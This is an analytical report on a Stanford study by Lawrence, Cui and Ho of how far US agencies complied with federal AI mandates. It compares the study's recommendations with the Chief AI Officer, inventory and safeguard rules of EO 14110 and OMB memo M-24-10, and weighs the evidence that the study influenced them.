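# Christie Lawrence's recommendations on federal AI leadership and their influence on later US policy

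## What did Lawrence and her co-authors find and recommend?

Christie Lawrence was the first author of a study, published in 2022 and again in 2023, that examined how far US federal agencies had carried out the duties on artificial intelligence given to them by Congress and the President. She was then studying law at Stanford and public policy at Harvard, and had earlier been a research director at the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018 to advise on AI and national defence. Her co-authors were Isaac Cui of Stanford Law School and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who directs the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) there. The three researchers could confirm only a small part of the required work, which they attributed to a shortage of leadership, expertise and clear instructions.

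After the study appeared, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, followed it with memo M-24-10 in March 2024. These measures required agencies to name Chief AI Officers, publish compliance plans and keep fuller lists of their AI uses. Some of these requirements look a good deal like the study's advice. The authors published twice and their advice changed, so judging how close the resemblance is requires knowing what they advised in each publication.

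The earlier version of the findings is *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (the 2022 report), a white paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) dated 20 December 2022. Eight months later, Lawrence, Cui and Ho presented the same findings, with fuller recommendations, at an academic conference in Montréal in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (the 2023 paper).

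### The three laws

The "three pillars" are two executive orders and a statute. President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, in February 2019. It deals mostly with research money, data, computing power and training, but it also required regulatory agencies to publish plans for how they would approach AI in the industries they oversee. His Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, covers the government's own use of AI. It sets out nine principles, including that systems should be lawful, accurate, secure and regularly monitored, and it required agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year, known as the AI use case inventory. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write guidance on buying and using AI, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed, and the General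 Services Administration to set up a centre to help other agencies adopt the technology.

A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, whoever is president. An executive order is the President's written direction to the executive branch. It must rest on powers that the Constitution or Congress gives the President, and a successor can revoke it without Congress. OMB memos turn an order or a statute into instructions for agencies, with templates and dates. Agencies follow them because OMB acts for the President and reviews their budgets.

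Lawrence and colleagues describe both orders and the Act as having the force of law, and contrast them with voluntary guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The force of law doesn't imply a penalty, however, because orders of this kind normally include a clause denying outsiders any right to enforce them in court. An official who misses a deadline therefore answers to superiors in the executive branch and perhaps to a congressional committee.

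### What agencies had done by November 2022

Lawrence and her co-authors went through the three texts and listed every line that required a federal body to act ("shall publish", "shall review", "shall consider"), which gave them 45 requirements. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched for public evidence that the responsible body had met each one. Where a requirement was vague or had no deadline, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

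They reported that agencies had implemented about 27 percent of the requirements and failed to implement 16 percent. For the other 58 percent the public record didn't settle the matter. (The abstract has the looser phrase "fewer than 40 percent".)

The 2023 paper contains two slips here that could mislead anyone quoting it. Its text gives the number of finished requirements as 11, but 11 of 45 is 24 percent, and the three counts in the text (11, 7 and 26) add up to 44. Twelve fits both the percentage and the total. The summary table also appears to have its "Implemented" and "Not Implemented" headings the wrong way round. Read as printed, it credits the government with two thirds of the AI in Government Act, although the authors state that none of the Act's four requirements with a deadline had been met. With the headings switched, only one set of whole numbers matches the percentages and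 adds up to 45:

| Law | Requirements | Done | Not done | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 13859 (AI leadership) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| EO 13960 (trustworthy AI in government) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The Act had the worst implementation record. OPM was due to give Congress a plan for the new job category by May 2021, and to create the category and provide the workforce estimates by July 2022. OMB's guidance on acquiring and using AI was due in October 2021, and agencies' plans for following it were due in April 2022. None of this had appeared. Some of the finished work was also late. OMB's memo on regulating AI and a report on cloud computing for researchers each came out about 16 months late.

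Lawrence and her co-authors then looked closely at two duties that each applied to many agencies. The plans required by EO 13859 were due in May 2021. Neither the order nor OMB's memo listed the agencies that had to write one, and when the authors asked a member of the responsible White House committee, they got no answer. They settled on 41: the cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Five had published a plan, and 88 percent had not. That figure depends somewhat on the authors' guess about which agencies were covered, but even without the independent regulators, 17 of the remaining 22 agencies had not published a plan. One of them was the Department of Transportation, which oversees civil aviation and car safety.

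The five plans varied widely. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, more than 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of the same template.

To check the inventories, Lawrence and her co-authors started with a federal directory of 278 agencies and removed those exempt from EO 13960 (defence, intelligence and the independent regulators), which left 220. They looked for each inventory at the web address suggested in official guidance, through a general web search, on the agency's own site and in the AI.gov library. Of the 220 agencies, 168 had no inventory of their own and no entries in a parent department's.

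One objection to that number is that many small agencies don't use AI and have nothing to list. So Lawrence and her co-authors narrowed the group, first to agencies with more than 400 employees, and then to large agencies already known to use AI. They identified those agencies from a 2020 survey of 142 agencies that Ho had co-written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. They also counted each group both with sub-agencies listed separately and with them included in their parent departments.

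| Group | Counted by | Without an inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All covered agencies | sub-agency | 168 of 220 (76%) |
| All covered agencies | parent | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 staff | sub-agency | 78 of 125 (62%) |
| More than 400 staff | parent | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Known AI use | sub-agency | 23 of 49 (47%) |
| Known AI use | parent | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the last row. Its table shows 11 of the 23 agencies without an inventory, but its text states that only 11 had published one, which would leave 12 without. Either way, about half lacked one, and this figure matters most because these agencies had something to disclose.

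### What the authors recommended

In their 2022 report, Lawrence and her co-authors wrote that they would "refrain from detailed recommendations", and they gave some advice alongside their findings instead of a list. In the executive summary on Stanford HAI's site, they inferred a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap" from how much of the required work remained undone. They called for better reporting and tracking of the requirements and said that agencies need leadership and resources. They wanted senior leadership in both the White House and the agencies, and funding from Congress. The summary doesn't mention a Chief AI Officer.

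In their 2023 paper, Lawrence and her colleagues make three recommendations. The most specific is that the White House and Congress must spell out in their mandates "which agencies and sub-agencies must comply", which applications of AI are covered, and "how to interpret non-responses". Agencies would then know what was required of them, and the public could tell when they hadn't done it. Each part of this recommendation addresses a problem the researchers encountered while reading the inventories.

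EO 13960 and its guidance didn't make clear whether an agency with no AI had to publish a page saying so, so a missing inventory could mean that the agency had none or that it had never looked. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did publish a page, which said it did "not currently have any relevant AI use cases". But according to FedScoop's August 2023 investigation, *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that’s a problem*, the 2020 survey had identified a prototype chatbot at HUD, and later that year HUD described plans for an AI chatbot at the Federal Housing Administration. HUD may still have been telling the truth in 2022, since the prototype may have been abandoned and the order exempts research and development. But a reader can't tell from the page, and the word "relevant" is open to interpretation.

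The difficulty over which agencies must comply mostly involves sub-agencies. Of the 49 AI uses in the Department of Commerce's inventory, 36 came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, and none came from the department's headquarters. NOAA may account for nearly three quarters of the department's AI, or it may have reported its uses more fully than other sub-agencies did. At the Department of Energy, incomplete reporting seems more likely. Its 45 listed uses all came from three offices, but a fourth, Fossil Energy, had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

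The order took its broad definition of AI from an earlier defence act. It covered any artificial system designed to "approximate a cognitive task", but the order exempted research and AI inside common commercial products. NOAA listed dozens of scientific tools under these rules, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) left out its Traveler Verification Service, which matches travellers' faces against stored photographs at the border. Secrecy is unlikely to explain this, because CBP had already published six privacy assessments of its biometric entry and exit checks and built a public website about them. FedScoop found the same pattern a year later. The Transportation Security Administration's inventory had one entry, a COVID-19 risk tool, and no facial recognition. The Department of Transportation removed an entry about air traffic staff using ChatGPT to help write code, calling it an error.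 The inventories could therefore include many research tools but miss systems that scan travellers' faces, which is nearly the opposite of what a transparency rule is for.

Lawrence and her co-authors write that Congress must give agencies more resources to obtain technical expertise if "bureaucratic capacity is to blame". They don't specify an amount or a programme.

They call for senior leaders at the White House and in agencies who treat the requirements "not as boxes to tick but as opportunities for strategic planning". In the conclusion, they name OMB and the National AI Initiative Office, then the White House's coordinating body, as sources of this leadership, and warn of the harm if nobody will "mandate senior personnel to discharge these responsibilities". That warning is the closest the body of the paper comes to recommending a Chief AI Officer. They want somebody senior to be made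 responsible, but don't specify the person's title, rank or powers, or who would appoint them.

Lawrence returned to the theme when she spoke to FedScoop in August 2023. The reporter paraphrased her as arguing that senior leaders in the White House and the agencies need the right staff, resources and authority to carry out legal requirements on AI. "Authority" is a useful addition, since a senior official with a budget can still lack power over the bureaus that hold the information. The United States had no national AI strategy, and she thought compliance with EO 13960, an order from a previous administration, still mattered because, with some other documents, it "kind of functions" as one. She also thought the episode held lessons for carrying out later orders and statutes. The Biden administration was preparing a new order at the time.

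Ho made the explicit call for Chief AI Officers separately, in testimony on 16 May 2023 to the Senate committee that oversees the workings of government. Ho (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, cited the 2022 report's findings that 88 percent of agencies had no AI plans, that inventories were patchy and that OPM's workforce forecast was overdue. He asked Congress to "empower Chief AI Officers" so that senior leadership within each agency would drive the work. His model was the Evidence Act, a 2018 statute that made agencies appoint officials responsible for data and for evaluating programmes. He also recommended new routes into government for technical specialists, a procurement system better suited to AI, and investment in digital infrastructure, including a national pool of computing power and data for researchers.

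The proposal is the best-known idea linked to Lawrence and her co-authors, but its relevance to their 2022 report is limited. Ho made it five months after the report, speaking in a personal capacity. In a footnote, he credited it to the first annual report of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President and of which he was a member.

### Does non-compliance show a lack of capacity?

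All of the recommendations depend on the explanation that agencies lacked capacity, and Lawrence and her co-authors are fairly open about having inferred this. They measured whether documents existed, but didn't compare agencies' staffing, budgets or leadership with their results, as a direct test would require.

They also address several objections to the measurements, including that they used only public sources and so may have missed some of what agencies did. They accept this, but reply that missed deadlines are damning anyway and that the difficulty of finding out is "itself telling". The reply is convincing for the AI plans and inventories, because agencies were required to publish them. It is weaker for the 26 requirements marked unknown, many of which never called for publication. Agencies may have met some of these, so the 27 percent is a minimum and the true figure could be much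 higher.

Another objection is that the count treats minor and major instructions as equal. Lawrence and colleagues agree that the provisions aren't equally important, and they published the line-by-line results so that others could weight them differently. They add that the unfinished items were hardly trivial, and these did include the job category for AI specialists, the estimate of how many more the government needed, and the guidance on acquiring and using AI. They respond to the suggestion that missed deadlines are normal everywhere with "Perhaps that is so", and note that few comparable studies exist. Without such studies, the findings can't show that agencies are any worse at AI mandates than at other kinds.

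Lawrence and her co-authors raise two other possible explanations for why agencies fell short. One is that agencies may put less effort into a policy they expect to be short-lived, and President Trump signed EO 13960 after losing the 2020 election. This explanation is more plausible because it could also apply to the earlier order. OMB didn't issue its instructions for the AI plans until 17 November 2020, two weeks after the vote. But it can't explain why the AI in Government Act had the worst record of the three, since a statute stays in force when the president changes.

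The other explanation is incentives. Agencies faced no penalty for skipping their inventories but might gain from submitting long ones. Lawrence and her co-authors suggest that NOAA's entries helped show why it deserved the additional AI funding it later received. Incentives are hard to separate from capacity, since an office that has few staff and answers to many superiors will drop tasks it isn't penalized for skipping. The authors cite earlier research on front-line officials, which found that such failures come more often from a lack of resources than from opposition.

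Their own cases suggest that "capacity" includes at least technical expertise and the authority to collect information from every office. If the problem were mainly technical expertise, the Department of Energy, with its national laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers, should have been among the best performers. But it wrote "None" throughout its AI plan and gathered inventory entries from three offices. CBP plainly had people who could document a facial recognition system at length. These agencies seem to have lacked a person whose job was to ask every office for its AI uses and who had the standing to insist on an answer. Lawrence and her co-authors noticed that each Energy office that reported had listed a single contact for all its AI, and they thought it plausible that the other offices had never designated anyone.

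Other parts of government surely do lack expertise. Ho told the Senate that fewer than 2 percent of new AI PhDs go into government, compared with 65 percent who go into industry, and he called technical talent the biggest obstacle to both using and regulating AI well. Expertise matters a great deal for building or judging an AI system, but less for publishing a list of the systems an agency already has. The evidence about plans and inventories supports the recommendations for clearer mandates and for responsible senior officials more firmly than the one for more money.

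## How closely do the rules of 2023 and 2024 match the recommendations?

The new rules match the advice closely on senior officials, fairly well on inventories and hardly at all on money. Nearly all the provisions to compare are in section 10 of EO 14110, which covers the government's own use of AI. The order, which the Federal Register (2023) published on 1 November 2023, also dealt with other subjects, including the safety of commercial models. President Biden gave OMB 150 days to turn section 10 into detailed instructions. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued them on the last permitted day, 28 March 2024, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memo known as M-24-10. The memo applied until OMB replaced it in April 2025.

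### Senior officials

Lawrence and colleagues had left open the title, rank and powers of the senior official they wanted in each agency. President Biden called the official the Chief AI Officer and gave every agency 60 days from OMB's instructions, until 27 May 2024, to appoint one. Agencies had to give OMB the officer's name by the same date, and to notify OMB within 30 days if the officer changed or the post fell vacant.

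Young required the chief AI officer at each CFO Act agency to belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal managers, or hold an equivalent post. The CFO Act agencies are the 24 largest departments and agencies, named in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. Other agencies could appoint someone at GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale.

M-24-10 gives the chief AI officer 21 duties, and several of them correspond to gaps that Lawrence and her co-authors found in 2022. The officer had to maintain the AI use case inventory, write the agency's plan for complying with the memo, and advise the chief financial officer on the resources it would take. The officer also had to advise the head of the agency on AI, promote its use, run a programme for managing its risks, and set up controls to prevent uses of AI that broke the rules.

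The rules are vaguer about whom the officer reports to. EO 14110 required OMB to specify "reporting structures", but M-24-10 doesn't name a superior. It requires only that the officer have "the necessary authority" and be senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's leaders, including the deputy secretary. An agency could also comply by giving the title to its chief information officer or chief data officer on top of their existing full-time job, provided that person had significant expertise in AI.

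Each CFO Act agency also had to set up an AI Governance Board within the same 60 days, chaired by the deputy secretary, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Neither could delegate the role. The full board had to meet at least twice a year and include officials responsible for budgets, privacy, civil rights, procurement and legal advice, and those in charge of AI in the agency's programme offices.

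The Energy and CBP cases suggested that nobody had the standing to get an answer from every office. M-24-10 doesn't explicitly require bureaus to answer the Chief AI Officer's questions, but it gives them a strong reason to. From 1 December 2024, an agency had to stop using any AI that affected people's rights or safety and lacked the required safeguards, and only the Chief AI Officer could waive a safeguard. A bureau that didn't disclose such a system could not lawfully have kept using it without the safeguards unless OMB granted an extension. The people who compiled the 2022 inventories had no comparable leverage.

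Lawrence and her co-authors also called for leadership from the White House, particularly from OMB. EO 14110 required OMB's director to convene and chair a council of agencies on the government's use of AI, with the head of the White House science office as vice-chair. This fully matches their recommendation, though the recommendation was general enough that many other arrangements would have satisfied it.

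### Plans, deadlines and waivers

In their 2022 report, Lawrence and her co-authors called for better reporting and tracking. M-24-10 required every agency to publish a compliance plan by 24 September 2024 and every two years after that until 2036, or else a written determination that it neither used nor expected to use AI covered by the memo. The AI in Government Act had already called for such plans, but they were among the items missing in 2022.

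Compliance plans under M-24-10 are separate from the EO 13859 plans for regulating AI in industry, which 88 percent of agencies had failed to publish. M-24-10 expressly excludes regulation of anyone outside government, so even a good compliance plan may not explain how an agency would approach AI in the industry it oversees.

Deadlines are much more prominent in the new rules. In Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), Lawrence, Ho and seven colleagues counted 150 requirements in EO 14110 and more than 50 federal bodies with the main responsibility for them. They found that 72 percent of the requirements had deadlines, and that 94 percent of those deadlines fell within a year. M-24-10 added its own deadlines and ended with a table showing who had to do what and by when, which the researchers had needed to work out line by line for the earlier orders.

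This fits a 2022 finding that, under the two earlier executive orders, agencies had carried out duties with deadlines more often than duties without them. But agencies had missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, so a deadline is clearly not enough. Part of the difference may also come from what outsiders can see, because a duty with a deadline usually ends in a document, whereas an instruction to "consider" or "prioritize" something may leave no trace. Stanford HAI allows for this, describing the duties with deadlines as more often implemented "or at least" publicly verifiable as implemented. Lawrence and her co-authors hadn't recommended deadlines as such, though the order's use of them is consistent with their evidence.

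According to the tracker, the deadlines may have been short because many of the tasks were already under way, or because the administration wanted to finish before a new president could revoke the order.

M-24-10 required much more than published plans for the riskiest systems. It calls AI "rights-impacting" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. "Safety-impacting" AI is the equivalent for threats to life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Before using either kind after 1 December 2024, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have someone uninvolved in its development review the results. The agency then had to keep monitoring the system.

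An agency that couldn't meet the date could ask OMB for a nonrenewable extension of up to a year. Its Chief AI Officer could also waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only if a written risk assessment showed that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer couldn't delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also had to publish a summary with the reasons, unless law or government-wide policy prevented it.

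OMB had to approve extensions, but M-24-10 gave it no say over waivers before they took effect. The official whose job included promoting AI could therefore decide when the memo's safeguards didn't apply. Publication was the main check on that power, and it worked only if someone at OMB or outside government read the summaries. Members of the public couldn't enforce the memo because it gave them no rights.

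### The inventories

EO 14110 required OMB to issue new inventory instructions every year. OMB published the first set, *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110*, on 14 August 2024, replacing the guidance under EO 13960. Lawrence and her co-authors had identified three ambiguities in the old system: what a missing inventory meant, which agencies and sub-agencies had to report, and what counted as AI.

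The new instructions removed most of the doubt about missing inventories. An agency that used AI had to submit its entries to OMB by 16 December 2024 and then publish its inventory at its own web address followed by "/ai". An agency that didn't currently use AI had to notify OMB and post a notice saying so at the same address. The old guidance had only encouraged agencies to use a standard address. If the page was missing, a reader could now conclude that the agency had broken the rule.

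OMB's rules would also have made it harder for HUD to say, as it had earlier, that it had no "relevant" AI uses. OMB required agencies to list planned uses, and counted a use as planned once an agency had committed money or staff to it or approved a formal plan. If HUD's housing chatbot had reached that stage, HUD would have had to include it in the inventory before launch.

The rules on which agencies must report improved less. M-24-10 covers the independent regulators, which EO 13960 and EO 14110 both left out. Young could include them because the memo is also based on two statutes that define "agency" more broadly. The Department of Defense had to publish totals instead of individual entries, and the intelligence agencies remained exempt. M-24-10 still defines agencies by reference to a statute instead of listing them, so anyone repeating the 2022 study would again have to draw up a list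 before counting.

Reporting by sub-agencies remains a problem. OMB's form has a field for the bureau responsible for each listed use, but neither M-24-10 nor the 2024 instructions require a bureau with nothing to report to declare this in its department's inventory. If Energy's fossil fuel office were missing again, a reader still couldn't tell whether it had no AI or hadn't replied.

The definition of "agency" is also hard to apply to the Department of Energy. In 2022, Lawrence and colleagues found that 34 of the department's 45 listed AI uses came from Idaho National Laboratory, which a contractor runs for the government. The statutory definition excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate. But M-24-10 covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, so it may cover much of the laboratory's work. The department would have had to decide which uses to count.

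OMB kept the broad statutory definition of AI that had caused trouble before and added notes on how to read it. Machine learning and generative AI count. No system is excluded for being too simple, but software that only follows human-written rules doesn't count. Agencies unsure whether to report a use had to "err on the side of inclusion".

The exemptions changed more than the definition did. Lawrence and her co-authors questioned EO 13960's exemption for common commercial products because an agency might rely on ChatGPT for something important. The 2024 instructions don't list this exemption, and they require agencies to report AI embedded in other products. The Department of Transportation's deleted entry about staff using ChatGPT to help write code would probably have qualified for inclusion under these instructions. This is debatable because the Advancing American AI Act, the statute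 behind the new inventories, still excludes common commercial products such as word processors from its definition of an AI system, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

Research and development stayed largely exempt from the inventory. Agencies had to list a research project only if it was already influencing decisions about individuals or had approval to move into regular use. M-24-10, by contrast, covers research intended to produce a particular application for the agency. A NOAA project to build a forecasting tool might therefore be subject to the memo but not appear in the inventory. The inventory instructions also exempt AI in national security systems.

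Agencies could leave an AI use out of the public list if disclosing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, for instance because it fell under a Freedom of Information Act exemption, but not to avoid embarrassment. They had to justify the omission and still include the use in published totals.

### Facial recognition at the border

CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which the 2022 inventory left out, is a good test of the old and new rules. CBP is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which EO 13960 covered, and the service matches faces to photographs, which falls within the order's definition of AI. The order's exemptions for sensitive and national security uses are hard to apply to a system that CBP itself had publicized, so CBP probably should have listed it in 2022. But a brief entry would likely have been enough because, as Lawrence and colleagues noted, the order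 didn't appear to require detailed documentation of data or models.

Under the 2024 rules the department would have had to list it and describe it in much more depth. Young listed purposes that agencies must presume to be rights-impacting, including using biometrics to determine whether people may cross the border. OMB's form has a dozen basic fields for every use, including its purpose, its outputs and whether it affects rights or safety. Systems further along in development have 22 more, including whether the system handles personal information, which contract paid for it and whether it uses demographic variables.

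Another 13 questions apply only to uses that affect rights or safety. The department would have had to report whether it had tested the system in real conditions, how it notified travellers, what it had done about differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and whether travellers could appeal a result or ask for a human check instead. A 2022 entry didn't have to include any of this information.

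The department still had ways to avoid some of this. Its Chief AI Officer could have determined that the system wasn't rights-impacting, perhaps by arguing that a border officer makes the decision and the face match is only one input. That argument would have depended on the words "principal basis" in the definition. The department would have had to document a risk assessment, report the determination to OMB and, in most cases, publish a summary. It would no longer have had to answer the 13 questions, but it would still have had to list the system. Keeping the whole entry secret would have been hard to justify when so much about the system was already public.

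### Money and expertise

Only Congress can appropriate money, so neither a president nor OMB could carry out the recommendation that Congress fund more technical expertise. The closest provision on funding in section 10 of the executive order required the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, an existing fund for upgrading government technology, to "consider" giving priority to AI projects for at least a year. M-24-10 required agency heads to consider what resources they would need to carry out the memo, "prioritizing current resources or requesting additional resources via the budget process".

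The order did more to address expertise. Stanford HAI counted 21 requirements on bringing AI specialists into government, more than on any other subject in the order. One gave the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to review whether agencies should be able to hire these specialists through a faster process. Others called for shared recruitment across agencies and guidance on extra pay. These measures could make it easier to fill a post, but an agency still needed the money to pay for it.

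Lawrence and her co-authors had warned that agencies might see the existing requirements as "unfunded mandates" and treat them as checklists. The new rules could have made this worse, because they added a senior post, a regular plan, a much longer inventory form and a set of safety tests without any new appropriation. OMB also required the CFO Act agencies to publish broader AI strategies by 28 March 2025, covering their future needs for staff, computing and investment. These strategies are closer to the strategic planning that Lawrence and her co-authors wanted, but smaller agencies didn't have to write them.

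| Recommendation | Matching provision | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership in the White House | Council of agencies with OMB's director as chair | Full |
| Senior, responsible officials in agencies | Chief AI Officers, and governance boards in the CFO Act agencies | Full |
| Better reporting and tracking | Public compliance plans and reports to OMB, but no duty to keep one public record for the whole government | Partial |
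| State which agencies and sub-agencies must comply | Wider definition of "agency", but no rule for silent bureaus | Partial |
| State which AI is covered | Notes on the definition and fewer exemptions, with an unclear boundary around research | Partial |
| Explain how to read a missing inventory | Compulsory notice from agencies with no AI, at a fixed address | Full |
| Use the requirements for strategic planning | AI strategies, from the CFO Act agencies only | Partial |
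| More technical expertise | Hiring and pay measures | Partial |
| Money from Congress | None; the order could only redirect existing funds | None |

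## Is there evidence that the report influenced those rules?

There is some evidence of influence, but most of it is indirect, and the strongest claims come from the report's own authors. The clearest evidence is that the National AI Advisory Committee cited the 2022 report in its first annual report, NAIAC (2023), when it urged President Biden in May 2023 to require a senior AI official in every agency. Biden imposed that requirement in October. But Ho sat on the committee, and a few agencies already had such officials. The 2022 report may also have prompted some agencies to publish overdue inventories, and it drew attention in Congress and the trade press.

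### Did agencies comply because of the report?

In their 2023 paper, Lawrence and colleagues list eight agencies that had published an inventory, or an explanation for not having one, since the 2022 report came out: the Departments of Education, the Interior, the Treasury and Transportation, HUD, OPM, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Small Business Administration. The authors claim credit only conditionally, writing that "to the extent that our research galvanized agency action", they applaud the agencies and the White House for taking the initiative.

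Lawrence, Ho and their co-authors were more confident three months later. In November 2023, they wrote for Stanford HAI that their 2022 tracker had brought "heightened pressure" and that they "began to observe more agencies fulfilling requirements". They offered no new evidence that the tracker had caused this, such as an official saying it had prompted a filing.

Eight agencies is a small number compared with the 61 parent agencies that had no inventory in 2022, and at most six of the eight were publishing one for the first time. HUD and the Interior already had inventory pages when the researchers did their count, and the Interior's page listed 65 uses.

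Most of the six agencies had probably compiled their lists before the report appeared. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB for fiscal year 2022, which ended several weeks before the Stanford search began. Education, the Treasury, Transportation, GSA and OPM had all submitted one, and the Small Business Administration had reported that it had no AI to list. If the 2022 report influenced these agencies, it probably did so by getting them to post a file they already had. This modest effect is plausible because posting a file takes almost no effort and a public count of missing web pages is embarrassing.

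Agencies might have filed in 2023 for other reasons. Inventories were due every year, so some would have appeared anyway, and better instructions may have helped. According to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*, from December 2023, the Department of Energy said it produced a larger and more accurate inventory in its second year after receiving "enhanced" guidance.

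Congress also required the inventory by law, in section 7225 of the defence act for fiscal year 2023. President Biden signed the act on 23 December 2022, three days after the date on the Stanford report. Congress had passed it before the report came out, so the report can't have caused the provision. But agencies got a new legal reason to file at almost the same time as the bad publicity, so it is very hard to separate the effects of the two.

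GAO's auditors also put pressure on agencies. They had started work in April 2022, eight months before the Stanford report, and were asking agencies about their inventories throughout this period. Officials whose inventories were missing may well have worried more about explaining this to Congress's auditors than about a university white paper.

Lawrence and her co-authors also suggest that the late filings could show the White House "shepherding compliance", because all but one of the late filers they knew of were CFO Act agencies, whose finances OMB oversees particularly closely. OMB may have been reacting to their report, but they have no direct evidence of that. The study covered almost every agency subject to the order, so there is no good comparison group for checking whether agencies it didn't criticize filed more slowly.

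By September 2023, before EO 14110, nearly all of the largest agencies had nominally complied. GAO looked at the 23 civilian CFO Act agencies and found that 18 had public inventories. HUD and the Small Business Administration said they had no AI uses, the National Science Foundation and USAID said they had none to make public, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt.

Of the 20 inventories for fiscal year 2022, 15 had gaps or errors. Nine agencies had between them listed 277 research projects that the rules excluded, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they weren't AI. Lawrence and her co-authors had warned that "formal compliance itself is not the goal".

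### Congress and the press

Ho presented the findings to Congress in his May 2023 Senate testimony. Two months later, Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the committee that heard him, and Republican Senator John Cornyn introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would have required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers. The bill never became law. The hearing may well have contributed to the bill, but Ho had credited his own call for such officers to NAIAC, so the senators could also have got the idea from NAIAC.

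Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), which Lawrence and Ho wrote with five colleagues, makes the broader claim that in 2023 Congress "responded to the criticisms raised by this research", along with media attention, by holding hearings and asking agencies for regular updates. It doesn't name the hearings. FedScoop mentions that a House Oversight subcommittee discussed the inventories in autumn 2023, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't show why the subcommittee took up the subject.

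The research's influence is hard to separate from that of the media attention, because some of the coverage grew out of the research. FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, interviewed Lawrence for its August 2023 investigation and looked for the same kinds of omission in the inventories. In December it credited "a major Stanford report" and its own "subsequent" articles with exposing the problems. This credit came from outside the research team, but FedScoop was also claiming some for itself.

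In FedScoop's *Stanford report* of January 2025, Madison Alder credited the 2022 study with exposing a problem, but not with bringing about the rules that followed. She called the study "comprehensive" and wrote that "since that paper" the Biden administration had issued its order and memos, which establishes only the sequence. Her article was about a later Stanford assessment commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States. The commission suggests that at least one federal body valued this kind of research, although the Conference had already worked with Ho on the 2020 survey of agencies' AI.

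### Did the auditors follow the researchers?

GAO's review is better evidence that Lawrence and her co-authors were broadly right than that they were influential. The auditors found incomplete inventories, overdue guidance and agencies unsure of their duties, and they made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. FedScoop described the findings as "echoing" the Stanford research. But the audit was well under way before the Stanford study appeared, and the body of GAO's review, including its footnotes, cites NAIAC's report without mentioning the Stanford study.

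The auditors also had information that outside researchers lacked, because they interviewed officials and collected internal documents. Lawrence and her co-authors had counted OPM's plan for an AI job category as missing. GAO found that OPM had given it to Congress in December 2021, late but a year before the Stanford report. The researchers had said that relying on public sources might lead to this kind of mistake.

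GAO also learned which agencies had to write plans for regulating AI, something the researchers had been unable to determine. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 agencies, but it had no record of telling them. Some agencies didn't know whether they were on the list. Only six said they had authority to regulate AI, and four of those had no plan. The Stanford count was 36 missing plans out of 41. In both counts, most plans were missing, but the number of agencies at fault depends heavily on which agencies were required to write one.

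### The advisory committee

If the Stanford study reached the President, it most likely did so through NAIAC. The committee's first report cites the study in four footnotes, all in the part on AI leadership in federal agencies.

NAIAC uses the study to support its argument there, writing that the assessment of the earlier orders and the AI in Government Act "reveals the importance of senior leadership and strategic planning" in each agency. It then points to a weakness in EO 13960, which told agencies to name an official responsible for carrying out the order but let them choose junior staff. Like Ho in his testimony, the committee preferred the Evidence Act's model, under which OMB also gave agencies guidance on designating the officials.

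GAO's later findings support this criticism. By September 2023 the largest agencies had somebody in charge of AI on paper, but some had nobody senior in the role. All 23 agencies had named at least one responsible official, including the exempt Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Seven of the 29 officials were chief technology officers and five were chief data officers, but Energy had chosen a senior program manager, and one of Agriculture's two was its lead data scientist.

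The committee's remedy is much more specific than anything in the 2022 report, and much of it later appeared in EO 14110 and M-24-10:

| NAIAC's proposal, May 2023 | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| An executive order requiring a senior AI official in each agency | Adopted |
| An OMB memo on how to choose and empower these officials | Adopted |
| One official to promote AI and also oversee its risks | Adopted |
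| Top-tier managers or political appointees only | Top-tier managers in CFO Act agencies; a lower grade allowed elsewhere |
| Governance bodies inside agencies | Required in CFO Act agencies |
| An AI strategy for every agency | Required in CFO Act agencies |
| A Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government | Not adopted |

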